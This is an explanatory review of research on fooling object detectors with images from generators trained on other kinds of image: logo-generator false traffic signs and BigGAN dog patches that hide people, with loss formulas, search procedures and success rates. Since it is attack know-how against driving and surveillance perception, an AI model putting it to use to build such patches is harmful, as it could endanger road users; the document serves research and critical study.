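# Attacking object detectors with images from a generator trained on a different kind of image

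## What does it mean for a generator and a detector to have different training domains?

Object detectors are neural networks that locate things in pictures. Cars use them to find traffic signs and pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find people. An adversarial attack on a detector is an input designed to make it err, for instance by reporting a sign where there is none or missing a person in plain view. Many attackers build such inputs by adjusting pixels directly. Others search the output of an image generator, a network that produces a particular kind of picture, for one that causes the error.

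A generator can be used to attack a sign or person detector without producing pictures of signs or people. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, made traffic-sign detectors respond to the output of a logo generator. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, hid people from detectors with generated pictures of dogs. The generator and the detector had different training domains in both cases, but the phrase "different training domains" means something different in each, and it has a third meaning in work on adversarial noise.

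### What a detector outputs

A classifier with K classes assigns one of them to each image as a whole, so a classifier of handwritten digits will label a photograph of a horse as a digit. A detector, by contrast, can return nothing if it finds none of its classes in the image. Kotuliak and colleagues write this as an extra outcome, ⊥.

A sign classifier can only output sign labels, so it is expected to give one to a logo. A sign detector can also report no detection, which is the correct output for a logo, so reporting the logo as a sign is an error.

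The YOLO family of detectors, which many of these attacks target, shows where the scores come from. In the original version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) presented in *You Only Look Once*, the network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has four numbers for its position and size and a fifth for confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards zero where a cell holds no object, and otherwise towards the degree of overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Each cell also outputs class probabilities, which answer a conditional question: if there is an object here, how likely is each class? The score of a box for a class is the product of the two:

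score = Pr(class | object) × confidence

A box with confidence 0.8 in a cell that gives "person" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 for "person". Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicates, usually by non-maximum suppression. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes this procedure, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

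Hu and colleagues use the common name *objectness* for the probability that a box holds any object. An attacker who wants to hide a person can lower either the objectness or the probability of "person", or both, because their product falls in each case.

Not every detector works in one pass. Faster R-CNN, another frequent target, first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies each region.

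### How average precision works

Researchers usually score detectors, and hiding attacks on them, by average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box of the same class with an intersection over union (IoU) above a cut-off, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

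Suppose a test set contains five people and the detector outputs five boxes, ranked here by score:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The detector never draws a box around two of the people, so recall stops at 0.6. For each level of recall, the area calculation uses the best precision available at that recall or any higher recall. This precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 from there to 0.6, and zero beyond that, so AP = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.

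If the person in the second row wears an adversarial shirt and their box vanishes, AP drops to 0.33. If the shirt only lowers their score from 0.90 to 0.30, AP drops to 0.45, even though an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would miss them in either case. AP averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure the share of people who escape detection.

Conventions for computing average precision also differ, and Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe two. The PASCAL VOC benchmark's older rule samples precision at 11 levels of recall, and the example above would score 0.59 under it. The COCO benchmark's rule samples 101 levels and averages over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes, though authors often write "mAP" when they measure only one class.

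Hu and colleagues treat the detector's boxes on the unaltered pictures as ground truth, so AP without a patch is 100% by construction. Their figures therefore measure how much a patch changes the detector's output, whether or not the original output was correct.

### Generators and latent vectors

Most of the generators in these attacks are part of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into an image G(z). The discriminator scores how likely an image is to have come from the training set rather than the generator. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that real images score higher and generated ones lower, then adjusts the generator's weights so that its images score higher. If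 training goes well, images generated from random latent vectors end up distributed much like the training images.

A generator's domain is the kind of image it learned to produce in training. A generator trained on logos outputs images that look like logos, provided its latent vectors are drawn as they were in training, usually from a standard normal distribution. Some generators also accept a class label. BigGAN, one of the two generators Hu and colleagues used, was trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and they set its label to "dog".

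The attacker keeps the generator's weights frozen and searches over its input, z. They start from a random z. At each step, they paste the image G(z) into a scene, run the detector, compute how to change each number in z to move the detector's score in the desired direction, and adjust z slightly. For BigGAN, z has 120 numbers, while the 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152, so the search covers a tiny part of the space of possible images. This restriction is deliberate, because as long as z stays near the values used in training, the resulting image should still look like a dog.

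There is no guarantee in advance that such a small region contains an image that causes an error, but *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) cites earlier work which found that it can. Kotuliak and colleagues point out that the method would work with any differentiable function from vectors to images, and that they chose a GAN because its images tend to look more convincing.

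### From small changes to whole new images

The best-known adversarial examples involve no generator. As Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) recount in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, researchers reported in 2014 that changes too faint for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. A famous case turns a panda into a "gibbon". Write f(x) for the classifier's label and o(x) for the label that a human would give. An image x is then a small-perturbation adversarial example if there is a correctly classified image x′ such that

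‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ o(x) = o(x′)

where ε is a small limit on the size of the change. The limit does two jobs: it keeps the attack inconspicuous, and it lets researchers assume that the human label has stayed the same.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped both the original image x′ and the perturbation bound ε from the definition. An *unrestricted* adversarial example is any image, among those people can sensibly label, for which f(x) ≠ o(x). This includes every small-perturbation example and many images that resemble no particular original. In their example, an attacker makes a new stop sign with a different font and size, which drivers still read as a stop sign, instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

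The difference is clear against defences that come with a proof. One digit classifier they attacked was certified to be fooled no more than 5.8% of the time by perturbations within ε = 0.1, but their generated digits fooled it 88.8% of the time. This does not break the defence, as they note, because the certificate only covered small changes, but it does show how limited such a guarantee is.

Without the limit, we can no longer assume that people would give an image its intended label. Song and colleagues had five crowdworkers look at each image and counted a success only when the majority saw the intended digit. Any claim that a generated patch "looks like a dog" or "looks like a logo" needs a similar check.

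### Which error, and with what access

Kotuliak and colleagues applied the idea of unrestricted adversarial examples to detectors. They define a false-positive attack, in which the detector reports one of its classes in an image that a human sees as natural and as belonging to none of those classes.

A hiding attack does the reverse, and it can succeed in more than one way. Nguyen and colleagues call an attack on a person detector untargeted if any output other than "person" counts as success, and targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong class. A pedestrian escapes person detection if the detector labels them as a dog or draws no box around them.

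AP is better for measuring attacks that hide objects than attacks that create false positives. Adding one false "person" box with a score of 0.99 to the table above lowers AP from 0.55 to 0.39, although the detector still finds everyone it found before. AP alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Kotuliak and colleagues instead report how often the search succeeds and the score the detector gives the false sign.

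Both attacks can use an adversarial patch, a visible picture placed in the scene, for example on a shirt or a billboard. An attacker can instead add faint noise to the whole photograph, but that requires control of the digital image, and Nguyen and colleagues note that such noise quickly loses its effect under real imaging conditions.

The search over z described above needs gradients from the detector, and therefore access to its weights. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) call this white-box access "usually untenable in the real world". A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs. One way around this is to build the attack on a model whose weights are available and then transfer it to the target detector.

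### Three meanings of "different domain"

Song and colleagues used *matched* generators, which are trained on the kind of image that the attacked model recognises. They attacked a digit classifier with a generator trained on digits, and a face classifier with one trained on faces. An *unmatched* generator is trained on another kind of image, a description that fits three quite different situations.

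In the logo attack, the generated object belongs to none of the detector's classes. The sign detectors that Kotuliak and colleagues attacked recognise prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs, so they should output no detection for a logo.

Logos, unlike signs, are missing from such a detector's list of classes, but that doesn't necessarily make them out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. Street photographs are full of shopfronts and billboards, so the detector has very likely processed many logos in training, as background. YOLO, for example, is trained to lower its confidence wherever there is no labelled object.

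The generator of the dog patch does not match the target class, "person", but many general-purpose detectors also have a dog class (COCO's 80 categories include both). Hu and colleagues give the example of a class error in which the detector classifies a person as a dog, which can only happen if "dog" is one of its classes. The patch might then work by suppressing the detection of the person, or by causing the detector to recognise a different object. The second explanation is not available for a logo, which is outside the label set, or for the same dog picture used against a detector whose only class is "person". The mismatch therefore depends on the detector as well as the generator.

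In work on perturbation generators, "different domain" has another meaning: the generator and the attacked model were trained on different collections of photographs. These generators take a photograph and output faint noise to add to it. Kotuliak and colleagues mention early examples that produce the noise directly, with no search over z. The noise depicts nothing, so there is no generated object to place inside or outside a label set. Success in this setting is therefore evidence about whether noise carries over between image collections, but poor evidence about whether a picture of one thing can pass for another.

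### When the mismatch is only partial

Even once "unmatched" is defined, it can be a matter of degree. Hu and colleagues used a second generator, StyleGAN2, trained on anime characters. A human would say a drawn character is not a person, or not exactly one, but a detector might respond to it as one. Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO, trained on natural photographs, beat older detectors by a wide margin on artwork.

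The dog generator has a less visible problem. Many ImageNet photographs of other things also contain people, so a generator trained on ImageNet is less remote from person detection than the category list suggests. Only 3 of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, annotated every face in the collection and found at least one in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%. The share of images with people in them is presumably higher, since a face count misses anyone photographed from behind.

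The share varies by category, from 58.9% for clothing to 1.7% for birds. Some dog pictures also include people, and Yang and colleagues print an example from the husky category. BigGAN learned all thousand categories with one set of weights, so even when its label is set to "dog", it is still a network trained on images containing many people.

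## How can a logo generator produce something a detector reads as a traffic sign?

Song and colleagues searched for images that fool classifiers, using generators trained on the same kind of image as the classifiers. Kotuliak and colleagues extended this kind of search to traffic sign detectors, using a logo generator. Most searches succeeded against two of the three detectors, and one in twenty against the third.

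### What counts as a false sign

Kotuliak and colleagues also give their definition of a false-positive attack in formal terms. A person's label o(x) is one of the K sign classes, or ν for a natural image of anything else, or φ for noise and other images that look unnatural. The detector's output d(x) is one of the K classes or ⊥. If I is the set of all digital images and O is the subset of natural images that show one of the K classes, then the unrestricted false-positive adversarial examples are

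A = { x ∈ I \ O : o(x) = ν and d(x) ∈ {1, …, K} }

This excludes two errors that might otherwise look like successes. If the detector reports a square of coloured static as a danger sign, the image doesn't qualify because static is φ. If it reports a danger sign as a prohibitory sign, the error is an ordinary misclassification because the image belongs to O.

The generator also has to meet two conditions. Every image it produces should be natural and show none of the K classes, and at least one image should trigger the detector. Each search tests the second condition, but the first is harder to guarantee. Many real logos are red circles or triangles, so a logo generator can presumably produce an image that a driver would take for a sign.

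### The search

The attacker in this study has white-box access to the detector and can place objects in the street, but can't alter the camera's images. They pick a street photograph x′ and a sign class c, and proceed as follows:

1. They draw a random latent vector z.
2. The generator turns z into a logo of 64 × 64 pixels.
3. They make a small random change, for example to the logo's size or position, and paste the logo over part of the photograph. The result is written GAN(z) ⊕ x′.
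4. The detector proposes boxes and scores each of them for class c.
5. They compute a loss from these scores and from z, and adjust z to lower it.

They then return to step 2 with the new z. Because the optimisation is noisy, the search succeeds only when the detector's confidence in class c stays above a threshold for five iterations in a row. It fails if this doesn't happen within 2,000 iterations.

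The threshold is 0.9 in the paper's text but 0.95 in its algorithm box, so a reader can't tell which value produced the published results. The difference matters because the same success rate would be more impressive at 0.95.

Step 5 requires computing derivatives from the detector's scores all the way back to z. Faster R-CNN prevents this between its two stages, where it selects regions to classify. Kotuliak and colleagues got around this with a technique from ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack on the same detector.

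### Why the loss adds up every box

The loss has two parts:

L = L₀ + κL₁

L₀ falls as the detector's confidence in class c rises, L₁ falls as z becomes more like the vectors used in training, and κ sets the balance between them.

If the attacked model gave one label per image, L₀ could simply be −log Pr[d(GAN(z)) = c]. This is about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. A detector, though, produces many proposals B₁, …, Bₙ, and the attacker doesn't know which of them will land on the logo. Kotuliak and colleagues therefore sum over all of them:

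L₀ = −Σᵢ log Pr[d(Bᵢ(GAN(z) ⊕ x′)) = c]

A proposal on the far side of the street adds to this total, but its score hardly depends on the logo, so it barely affects how z changes. Several proposals may cover all or part of the logo, and optimizing the sum raises all their scores together. Kotuliak and colleagues see this as an advantage because the detector may then find several signs in one logo.

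Later work suggests that it can also be a weakness. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made false signs with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. They computed the detection loss only over the boxes that overlapped most with the pasted object, and ignored any box that already scored above the detector's threshold. The overlap filter raised the success rate of their false stop signs from 19.2% to 82.2%. Without it, the detector found signs in the background of the generated picture or in fragments of the main object. A logo generator doesn't produce a background, so the filter might matter less for one, but nobody has published that comparison.

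In the code, Kotuliak and colleagues replaced the log-probabilities with the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities. A higher raw score always means a higher probability, so using the scores still moves the search toward higher probabilities. If they only added up these scores, however, the loss would keep falling as a box's probability rose from 0.99 to 0.999, which doesn't help the attacker.

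### How the KL term keeps the logo natural

*Logo Synthesis and Manipulation with Clustered Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced the logo generator, which learned to produce reasonable images only for vectors from the distribution used in training. Without L₁, the search can move z away from that distribution.

L₁ measures how far z has strayed. Kotuliak and colleagues treat the entries of z as a sample from some normal distribution, compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between that normal distribution and the standard one:

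L₁ = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1. When μ = 0 and σ = 2, it is −0.69 + 2 − 0.5, or about 0.81. The table lists other cases.

| Entries of z | Mean | Standard deviation | Cost L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Too spread out | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Too close together | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Shifted upwards | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 99 zeros and a single 10 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

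The last row shows the limits of this check. A standard normal distribution almost never produces a 10 (the odds are worse than one in 10²²) or 99 exact zeros. Yet this vector gets a lower penalty than an ordinary random draw of 100 entries, whose penalty averages about 0.01 because its mean and standard deviation are never exactly 0 and 1. The formula contains only the mean and the variance, so a vector passes if those two values are right, however untypical its entries are.

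Kotuliak and colleagues compared random logos with logos from two searches, one with κ = 0 and one with the KL term. The logos from the κ = 0 search looked worse, and the unnatural ones came from vectors with high variance. The KL term penalises high variance directly, so it seems to address the failure that occurred in practice.

### What the random changes do

The random changes in step 3 follow a method called Expectation over Transformation. A logo optimised for one exact position and brightness may fail when either changes. Averaging the loss over many small variations favours logos that work across all of them. Kotuliak and colleagues varied the logo's position and size, the brightness of the whole image, and the amount of smoothing.

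They expected the random changes to make the logos more robust, but the gain was small. The effect on the search was more noticeable, with the success rate within 2,000 iterations rising by 10% (they don't specify whether this means percentage points). They suggest that the random changes make the search explore more of the latent space. They hypothesise that robustness improved only slightly because the generator already produces large, clearly separated areas of flat colour, which survive blurring and resizing. If so, a logo generator is a convenient choice for this attack, and a generator of finely textured images might benefit more from the random changes.

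### How often the search succeeded

The three detectors came from an earlier comparison of traffic-sign detectors. Two are versions of Faster R-CNN that use different image-processing networks, ResNet-101 and Inception v2. The third, SSD MobileNet, is a faster detector that works in a single pass.

| Detector | mAP on real signs | Time per image | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 95.08 | 123 ms | 67% |
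| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 90.62 | 59 ms | 76% |
| SSD MobileNet | 61.64 | 15 ms | 5% |

The most accurate detectors were also the easiest to fool, but this is weak evidence of a general link between accuracy and robustness, because image resizing hampered the attack on SSD MobileNet. That detector first shrinks each 1200 × 720 photograph to 300 × 300, which reduces a 64 × 64 logo to about 16 × 27 pixels. The gradient for each remaining pixel then spreads over several pixels of the original logo, and the search stalls.

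Kotuliak and colleagues worked around this by shrinking the photograph before pasting the full-size logo onto it, so that the logo filled much more of the scene during the search. They report that the resulting logos also work at smaller sizes, since SSD MobileNet detects objects at several scales. Even so, only 5% of searches succeeded. The detector's poor accuracy may be part of the reason, because a detector that often misses real signs may also rarely give a false one a confidence of 0.9.

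An attacker can make up for a low success rate by repeating the search from different starting points. If the searches are independent and 5% succeed, the attacker needs 20 on average, which take at most about 40,000 iterations in total, and can run them all before going near a road. Some of the finished logos also fooled detectors that weren't used in the search, and some worked when printed.

Kotuliak and colleagues don't report how often a random logo, chosen without a search, triggers the same detectors. They printed and photographed two ordinary logos, and no detector identified either as a sign. Two logos are too few to establish a rate, but a detector with an mAP of 95 can't be mistaking shop logos for signs very often.

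### Would people see a logo?

The definition requires that people see a natural object that is not a sign, and the paper's evidence for this is weak. Kotuliak and colleagues describe the adversarial logos as indistinguishable from the generator's ordinary output, but they base this on their own comparison of sample pictures. They did not have other people judge the logos. A study that did would need to ask both whether a logo looks natural and whether it looks like a sign, since a search that rewards resemblance to a danger sign could well produce a red triangle.

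Their second generator adds little evidence. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships, frogs and lorries, to show that the method isn't specific to logos. They print examples of its adversarial and ordinary images and note that the two sets are of similar quality, but they give no success rate for this generator. The 67%, 76% and 5% therefore apply to logos only.

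### Earlier and later false positives

Kotuliak and colleagues believe that theirs is the first work on unrestricted false-positive examples for object detectors. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) had already used a generative method to produce false positives, but against classifiers. Other researchers had made a detector report a stop sign where people saw none, but they did this by directly optimising a sticker, which was conspicuous, without using a generator.

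The closest later test of the idea replaces logos with road surfaces. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, attacked detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions from a car's cameras. They trained a generator on more than 2,000 drone photographs of bare road and used it to design posters, 2 m by 4 m, that lie flat on the ground 7 to 10 m from the car. An attack succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. For one of their six detectors, they compared several kinds of poster in simulated scenes:

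| What lies on the road | Ghost vehicle reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% |
| Randomly initialised poster | 8.0% |
| Ordinary road generator, with latent search | 26.7% |
| Generator trained against the detector, random latent vector | 23.4% |
| Generator trained against the detector, with latent search | 62.6% |
| Photograph of a real vehicle | 30.4% |

The ordinary road generator with a latent search is essentially the logo method with a different generator and target. It clearly beats a random poster, which supports the basic claim that an unmatched generator can produce images that cause false detections, but it does slightly worse than a flat photograph of a car. Its rate is well below the 67% and 76% for logos, even though Wang and colleagues counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1. But they allowed fewer than 50 updates per search, compared with 2,000 for the logos, and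 a ghost vehicle in three dimensions may be harder to produce.

The big improvement came from training the generator against the detector as well as on road photographs. The detector then shapes the generator's weights, so the generator is no longer an off-the-shelf model of road surfaces. Wang and colleagues also dropped the KL term and kept z within a fixed distance of its random starting point. If that distance is small, z cannot be a vector like the one with 99 zeros and a 10. Keeping the natural look still makes the attack less effective, as an earlier attack that directly optimised the poster's pixels reached 91% against the same type of detector.

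Other researchers have made false signs without a search. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) gave text-to-image diffusion models prompts such as "blue stop sign" or "square stop sign". When the prompt changed only the wording on the sign, five detectors still found a stop sign in an average of 88% of the images from the most effective model. The rate fell to 32% when the prompt changed shape, colour, wording and pattern together.

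Sato and colleagues asked 82 people, and 7% saw a stop sign in the pictures with altered wording. However, only 65% saw one in photographs of real stop signs, so the question or the pictures must have confused some of them. Unlike the logos, the pictures with altered wording come from a prompt that still contains the words "stop sign", so the generator starts from the target class and removes some of its features.

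Ma and colleagues combined a diffusion model with a search to make pictures that would pass as advertising logos or graffiti. To keep the pictures from looking like signs, they added a loss that uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare each picture with a description of the decoration alone, such as a painted ghost. Without this loss, the success rate rose from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the images often contained the word "STOP". Among 121 participants, 21% thought the finished pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

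Their success rate was only 14.6% for a Chinese 5 km/h speed-limit sign, which they say their diffusion model had not learned to draw. It rose to 82.5% when they started the search from a picture of the real sign and used the prompt to change its appearance. The logo generator had no training on signs either, yet it succeeded in most searches against Faster R-CNN. It may have done better because its false signs could be less specific. The detectors in the logo study recognised three broad categories of sign, for which a coloured ring or triangle may be enough, while the detector for Chinese signs had to report one particular speed limit out of 50 classes.

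## How can a generated picture of a dog hide a person?

Hu and colleagues ran much the same search as in the logo attack, but in the opposite direction. They looked for a picture of a dog that stops a detector from finding the person wearing it, and found one that works well against the detector used in the search. A patch made with no attempt at a natural look worked better, and Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look natural unavoidably weakens it somewhat.

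### How the search works

The attacker again has white-box access to the detector and adjusts z step by step, this time with a frozen BigGAN set to "dog". The attacker also needs photographs of people. Hu and colleagues used pedestrian photographs from the INRIA person dataset, 614 to build the patch and 288 to test it. The attacker runs the detector on the unaltered photographs to locate the people, then pastes each new patch P over every person's clothing and computes the loss. After each adjustment, the attacker clips any entry of z that has passed a fixed limit.

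Each logo search used a single street photograph. Here the loss is averaged over a batch of photographs, so one patch has to hide many people in different poses and at different distances. A person in the dataset can fill anywhere from 0.2% to 44.8% of the image.

### Why the loss removes boxes

The loss has two parts:

L = L_det + 0.1 × L_tv

L_det depends on the detector's output. For a batch of N photographs it is

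L_det = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ [obj(i, j) × person(i, j)]

where obj(i, j) is the objectness of box j in photograph i, and person(i, j) is the probability that the box holds a person. L_det is therefore the score of the strongest person box, averaged over the photographs.

Suppose the detector draws three boxes in a photograph, with "person" scores of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.30. The loss is the highest score, 0.90, and the search changes z to lower it. Once it drops below 0.72, the second box has the highest score, and the search tries to lower that one instead. If the highest score falls below the detector's threshold, the scores of all the other person boxes are below the threshold too.

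To hide a person, the attack must push every box on them below the detection threshold, because the detector still finds them if one box remains. Making the detector report a false sign takes only one box above the threshold, and the logo attack raises the scores of all boxes together. In the dog attack, a new box can't lower the loss. If the detector adds a "dog" box but the person's box doesn't change, the loss stays at 0.90.

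Hu and colleagues lower both factors of the score, but this may not be the best choice. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, had already built patches that hide people, by adjusting pixels directly without a generator. They compared three versions of the loss against YOLOv2 and measured how many people the detector still found at a fixed threshold:

| What the search lowers | People still detected |
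|---|---|
| Objectness | 26.46% |
| Objectness × person probability | 39.31% |
| Person probability | 77.58% |
| Nothing (patch of random noise) | 87.14% |

Thys and colleagues found that lowering the person probability alone achieved little and tends to switch the detection to another class. One of the patches they made by lowering the product looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. They warn that such a patch transfers less well to detectors that have no teddy bear class. A dog patch could work similarly on a detector with a dog class, although the loss doesn't specifically encourage this.

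The second part of the loss, L_tv, is the total variation of the patch, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ √[(P(i+1, j) − P(i, j))² + (P(i, j+1) − P(i, j))²]

If a pixel differs from the one below it by 0.3 and from the one to its right by 0.4, it adds 0.5 to the sum. The sum is zero for a patch of one flat colour and large for fine speckle. Thys and colleagues used the same term to keep their patches from turning into noise.

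### How well the patch hid people

In the best-known result, a dog patch built using YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLO, reduced that detector's AP for people from 100 to 8.67. Patches of plain colour or random noise left it between 59 and 76. The patch from Thys and colleagues, which was not constrained to look natural, reduced it to 3.25.

The difference of about five points understates the cost of using a dog. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, note that the unconstrained patch was trained on YOLOv2. Its 3.25 is therefore a transfer result, and it still beat a dog patch built for the very detector in the test. Hu and colleagues' own figures allow a fairer comparison:

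| Patch | Built on | AP on YOLOv2 | AP on YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 8.67 |
| Dog | YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 24.89 |
| Unconstrained | YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 3.25 |

When both patches are built on YOLOv2, the unconstrained patch is about 10 points stronger on YOLOv2 and more than 20 points stronger on YOLOv4-tiny.

The figure of 8.67 also depends on a good starting point. According to *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), three searches from different random vectors gave an average AP of 14.95, with a standard deviation of 4.44. The 8.67 patch appears to be one of the three. If so, the average and standard deviation imply that the other two scored about 18 each. An attacker can reach 8.67 by running several searches and keeping the best patch, but a single search may well give an AP twice as high.

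Luck may also explain an odd result on a second dataset, MPII, from which Hu and colleagues took pictures of people running, walking and dancing. The patch built on INRIA photographs reduced AP on the MPII test pictures to 0.51, while a patch built on MPII's own photographs reduced it only to 7.92. On the combined test set, a patch built on both datasets reduced AP to 11.68, compared with 2.69 for the INRIA patch. Hu and colleagues suspect the datasets are too different for joint training to help. But they used a different starting point for each dataset, which alone could explain differences of this size.

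Randomly distorting the patch during the search helped the logo attack modestly and helped even less here. Hu and colleagues simulated rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering. When the test included all of these distortions, AP was 63.37 with a patch built without them and 60.44 with one built with them, so neither patch hid people well. Hu and colleagues suggest that the generator's latent space may be too limited to contain a dog that withstands every distortion.

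### How large the patch has to be

Hu and colleagues normally make the patch 20% of the size of the person's box, which they equate with about 30 × 40 cm on an ordinary adult. They also tried other sizes against YOLOv4-tiny, and split the results by how much of the photograph the person's box fills:

| Patch size relative to the person's box | AP, all people | AP, box fills up to 20% of photograph | AP, box fills more than 20% |
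|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.64 | 1.41 | 13.50 |
| 25% | 5.92 | 5.39 | 21.98 |
| 20% | 17.27 | 16.91 | 27.59 |
| 15% | 36.82 | 36.50 | 44.83 |
| 10% | 74.60 | 75.48 | 55.17 |
| 5% | 95.04 | 94.82 | 100.0 |

The attack depends heavily on the size of the patch. At 5% the patch has almost no effect, and between 10% and 15% the AP halves. A larger patch gives the search more pixels to adjust, but it also covers more of the person, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the picture.

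Hu and colleagues conclude that people who appear larger are harder to hide. That holds at every size except 10%, where the order is reversed. The AP of 17.27 at the normal size is about double the main reported result of 8.67, and close to what the other two starting points seem to have given.

### Whether people find the patches natural

The generator is meant to avoid the garish patterns that earlier attacks produced. Hu and colleagues tested this in two surveys, each with a different group of 24 people.

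In the first survey, participants saw three generated patches mixed with 12 patches from earlier attacks, and voted for each one that looked natural. Two of the generated patches received 66.7% and 75.0% of the possible votes. A patch from Thys and colleagues received 8.3%, and one from another unconstrained attack 50.0%. In the second survey, participants judged six generated patches and six real pictures. A generated dog received 62.5%, compared with 100% for a photograph of a dog.

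With 24 voters, 66.7% is 16 people and 50.0% is 12. The 95% confidence interval for 66.7% is roughly 47% to 82%, so the survey can't establish that this generated patch looks more natural than the patch with 12 votes. Only two people chose the 8.3% patch, and that gap is too large to be chance.

A larger survey was much less favourable. Lin and colleagues, who share an author with the original study, showed 114 people their own examples of natural patches, then asked them to rate other patches as natural or unnatural. Hu and colleagues' patch was rated natural by 14.03%, compared with 2.63% for the unconstrained patch from Thys and colleagues and 69.29% for Lin and colleagues' own patch, which they made with a diffusion model.

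The 14% and 62–75% figures don't necessarily conflict. A dog that looks acceptable next to bright abstract patterns may look poor next to a better generator's output, and the examples may have raised people's standards. Both surveys found the dog patches more natural than the patch from Thys and colleagues, but neither supports a fixed figure for how natural they look.

### A loose limit on the latent vector

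Hu and colleagues keep z close to the vectors used in training by limiting each of its entries to the range from −τ to τ. If τ is 50 and an entry reaches 63, they set it to 50. They say τ lets the attacker trade realism for attack strength, and they use τ = 50 unless they state otherwise.

This limit is very loose. In more than 99% of draws from a standard normal distribution, all 120 entries lie between −4 and 4. The chance that a given entry falls outside −50 to 50 is below one in 10⁵⁴⁴. The clip therefore allows vectors that never occurred in the generator's training, and there is no reason to expect them to produce a realistic dog.

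Tightening the clip would only partly solve this. With τ = 3, it would leave about 72% of random draws unchanged, but it would still allow a vector whose entries are all exactly 3. The KL term in the logo attack constrains the distribution of the entries instead, so it would give a penalty of about 1,246 to a vector that alternates between 50 and −50, which Hu and colleagues' clip allows.

The patches still look more or less like dogs, so something besides the clip must be helping. The label stays fixed at "dog" throughout the search, the smoothness term discourages noise, and a search may end before z has moved very far. Lapid and colleagues, who also search a GAN's latent space, add a classification loss meant to keep the patch realistic. Unlike a clip, this loss depends on the image itself, so it can penalize a patch that stops looking realistic.

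### Does a natural appearance cost attack strength?

Hu and colleagues write that there is "inevitably a trade-off" between how natural a patch looks and how well it works. They argue that adversarial attacks exploit distortions that a detector happens to respond to strongly. Training on a large collection of photographs makes a detector insensitive to most distortions that occur naturally. A more natural-looking patch is closer to those distortions, so it should have less effect.

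In a test of this, ten people ranked five patches by how natural they looked. Each patch was made from a latent vector, z, with a different largest entry. Patches with larger maximum entries ranked as less natural and hid people better. This is good evidence that moving z further from its usual range makes a patch better at hiding people but less natural-looking. But five patches from one generator can't show that every natural-looking pattern must be weak.

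A simpler reason to expect dog patches to be weaker is that an attacker who adjusts pixels freely can also produce every image that BigGAN can, so the best dog patch can't be stronger than the best patch of any kind. This doesn't establish how large the gap is, and it applies only to the best possible patches, which attackers' searches may not find. A better generator or search could therefore improve a patch's appearance without weakening it.

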